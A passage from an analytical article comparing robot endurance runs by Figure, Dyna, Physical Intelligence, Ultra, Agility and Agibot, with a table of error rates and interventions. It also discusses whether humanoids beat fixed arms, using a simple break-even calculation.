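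The perfect score covers only that one decision, not dropped or misplaced items. The strength of the result also depends on how many products the robots checked. After 300 correct checks in a row, a true error rate of 1 per cent would still be possible, while 30,000 would make the result very strong. Unlike Figure's run, this one used an actual production line, but the source calls it a "prototype validation", so it was still a trial.

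The table sets these runs beside Figure's.

| Run | Hours | Task | Error rate | Interventions | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, May 2026 | 200 | Sorting 249,560 packages | Unpublished | None, by Figure's account | Figure, with a public video |
| Figure 02 at BMW, 2025 | More than 1,250 | Loading more than 90,000 parts | Unpublished (target: under 1% of cycles) | Unpublished (target: none per shift) | Figure, and BMW for the number of cars |
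| Dyna, 2025 | 24 | Folding more than 850 napkins | 0.6% | None, by Dyna's account | Dyna, with quality ratings set by a client |
| π*0.6, espresso, 2025 | 13 or 18 | Making espresso drinks | Under 10%, in separate tests | Unknown | Physical Intelligence's own raters |
| π*0.6, boxes, 2025 | Several | Assembling 59 boxes | About 10%, in separate tests | Unknown | Physical Intelligence's own raters |
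| Ultra, early 2026 | One shift | Packing customer orders | No figure for the shift | Remote help for about 3.6% of the shift | Ultra, at a customer's site |
| Digit at GXO, 2024–2025 | Unpublished | Moving more than 100,000 totes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Agility |
| Agibot, June 2026 | Up to 144 | Loading and unloading on a tablet line | 0% in telling good products from faulty ones | Unknown | Agibot, at a customer's factory |

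Figure's robots handled the most items in the livestreamed run, which is also the only run the public could watch in full. The runs with published error rates are shorter or much slower. For every run, the numbers come mainly from the company that made the robot or its control model. BMW, GXO and Ultra's customers could publish independent numbers, but the only one here is BMW's count of cars.

### A humanoid at a fixed station

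Two of these runs raise the question of whether Figure's job needed a humanoid. Dyna's stationary arms ran for 24 hours without legs, batteries or handoffs. Ultra says its robots fit into existing packing stations and start useful work within hours. Both companies' robots handled soft, irregular objects, which are difficult for conventional machines.

Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". He argues that simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less, Carscoops reports. Car factories are already heavily automated, which leaves less for humanoids to improve. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. Its head of product, Sterling Anderson, has said hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are".

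The objection is convincing for the sorting station in the livestream, because the robots needed legs mainly to reach the conveyor and return to their chargers. An arm with a power cable doesn't need to do either. Marco Walther's proposal to put robot torsos on both sides of the belt would also have removed the risk of a fall.

Supporters of humanoids reply that a station may not need a robot all day. Karim Virani, commenting on the livestream, described a robot walking to wherever a worker was missing. Agility makes a similar argument for Digit, which can use equipment designed for people and do unrelated tasks without extensive changes to the building.

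The value of this flexibility depends on how long each job lasts. Suppose each job takes *h* hours a day and would otherwise need its own fixed machine. A team of humanoids that works around the clock can cover 24/*h* jobs, as long as they fall at different times, so the team is worth up to 24/*h* times the price of one machine. For six jobs of four hours each, the team could cost six times as much as one machine and still break even. For a sorting line that runs all day, 24/*h* is 1, so the team could cost no more than one machine.

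Figure's livestream therefore showed the humanoid doing the kind of job where its main advantage matters least. The choice was reasonable for an endurance test, since a continuous job is the simplest way to accumulate hours. But it makes the 200 hours weak evidence that a parcel company should buy humanoids instead of fixed arms.

The calculation also assumes that the robot can already do all six jobs, each as fast as the machine. A humanoid can walk to the next station in a minute, but learning the job there may take months. Figure presented its first sorting policy in February 2025 and took more than three months to develop the version used in the one-hour run. At BMW, the first demonstration of sequencing came about seven months after Figure's report on the sheet-metal job and used a new generation of robot.

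BMW's sequencing job is a better case for a mobile robot. Figure claims that fixed automation or a six-axis arm could not do it, because the robot has to pick parts from shifting positions and then pull the cart along the line. An arm bolted to the floor can't follow a cart, but one on wheels might, and BMW already plans to use a wheeled transport robot or a tugger train for the next stage. Legs would be more clearly useful on stairs, over cables or in gaps too narrow for a wheeled base, but the published description of the job includes none of these.

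Digit provides the best evidence so far that one humanoid can do more than one job for a customer. At GXO it has moved totes from mobile robots to a conveyor and stacked them on the floor. Both jobs involve the same containers in the same building, so switching between them is much easier than going from packages to car parts. Agility doesn't say how many of the 100,000 totes Digit handled in each job, or how long it took to learn the second.
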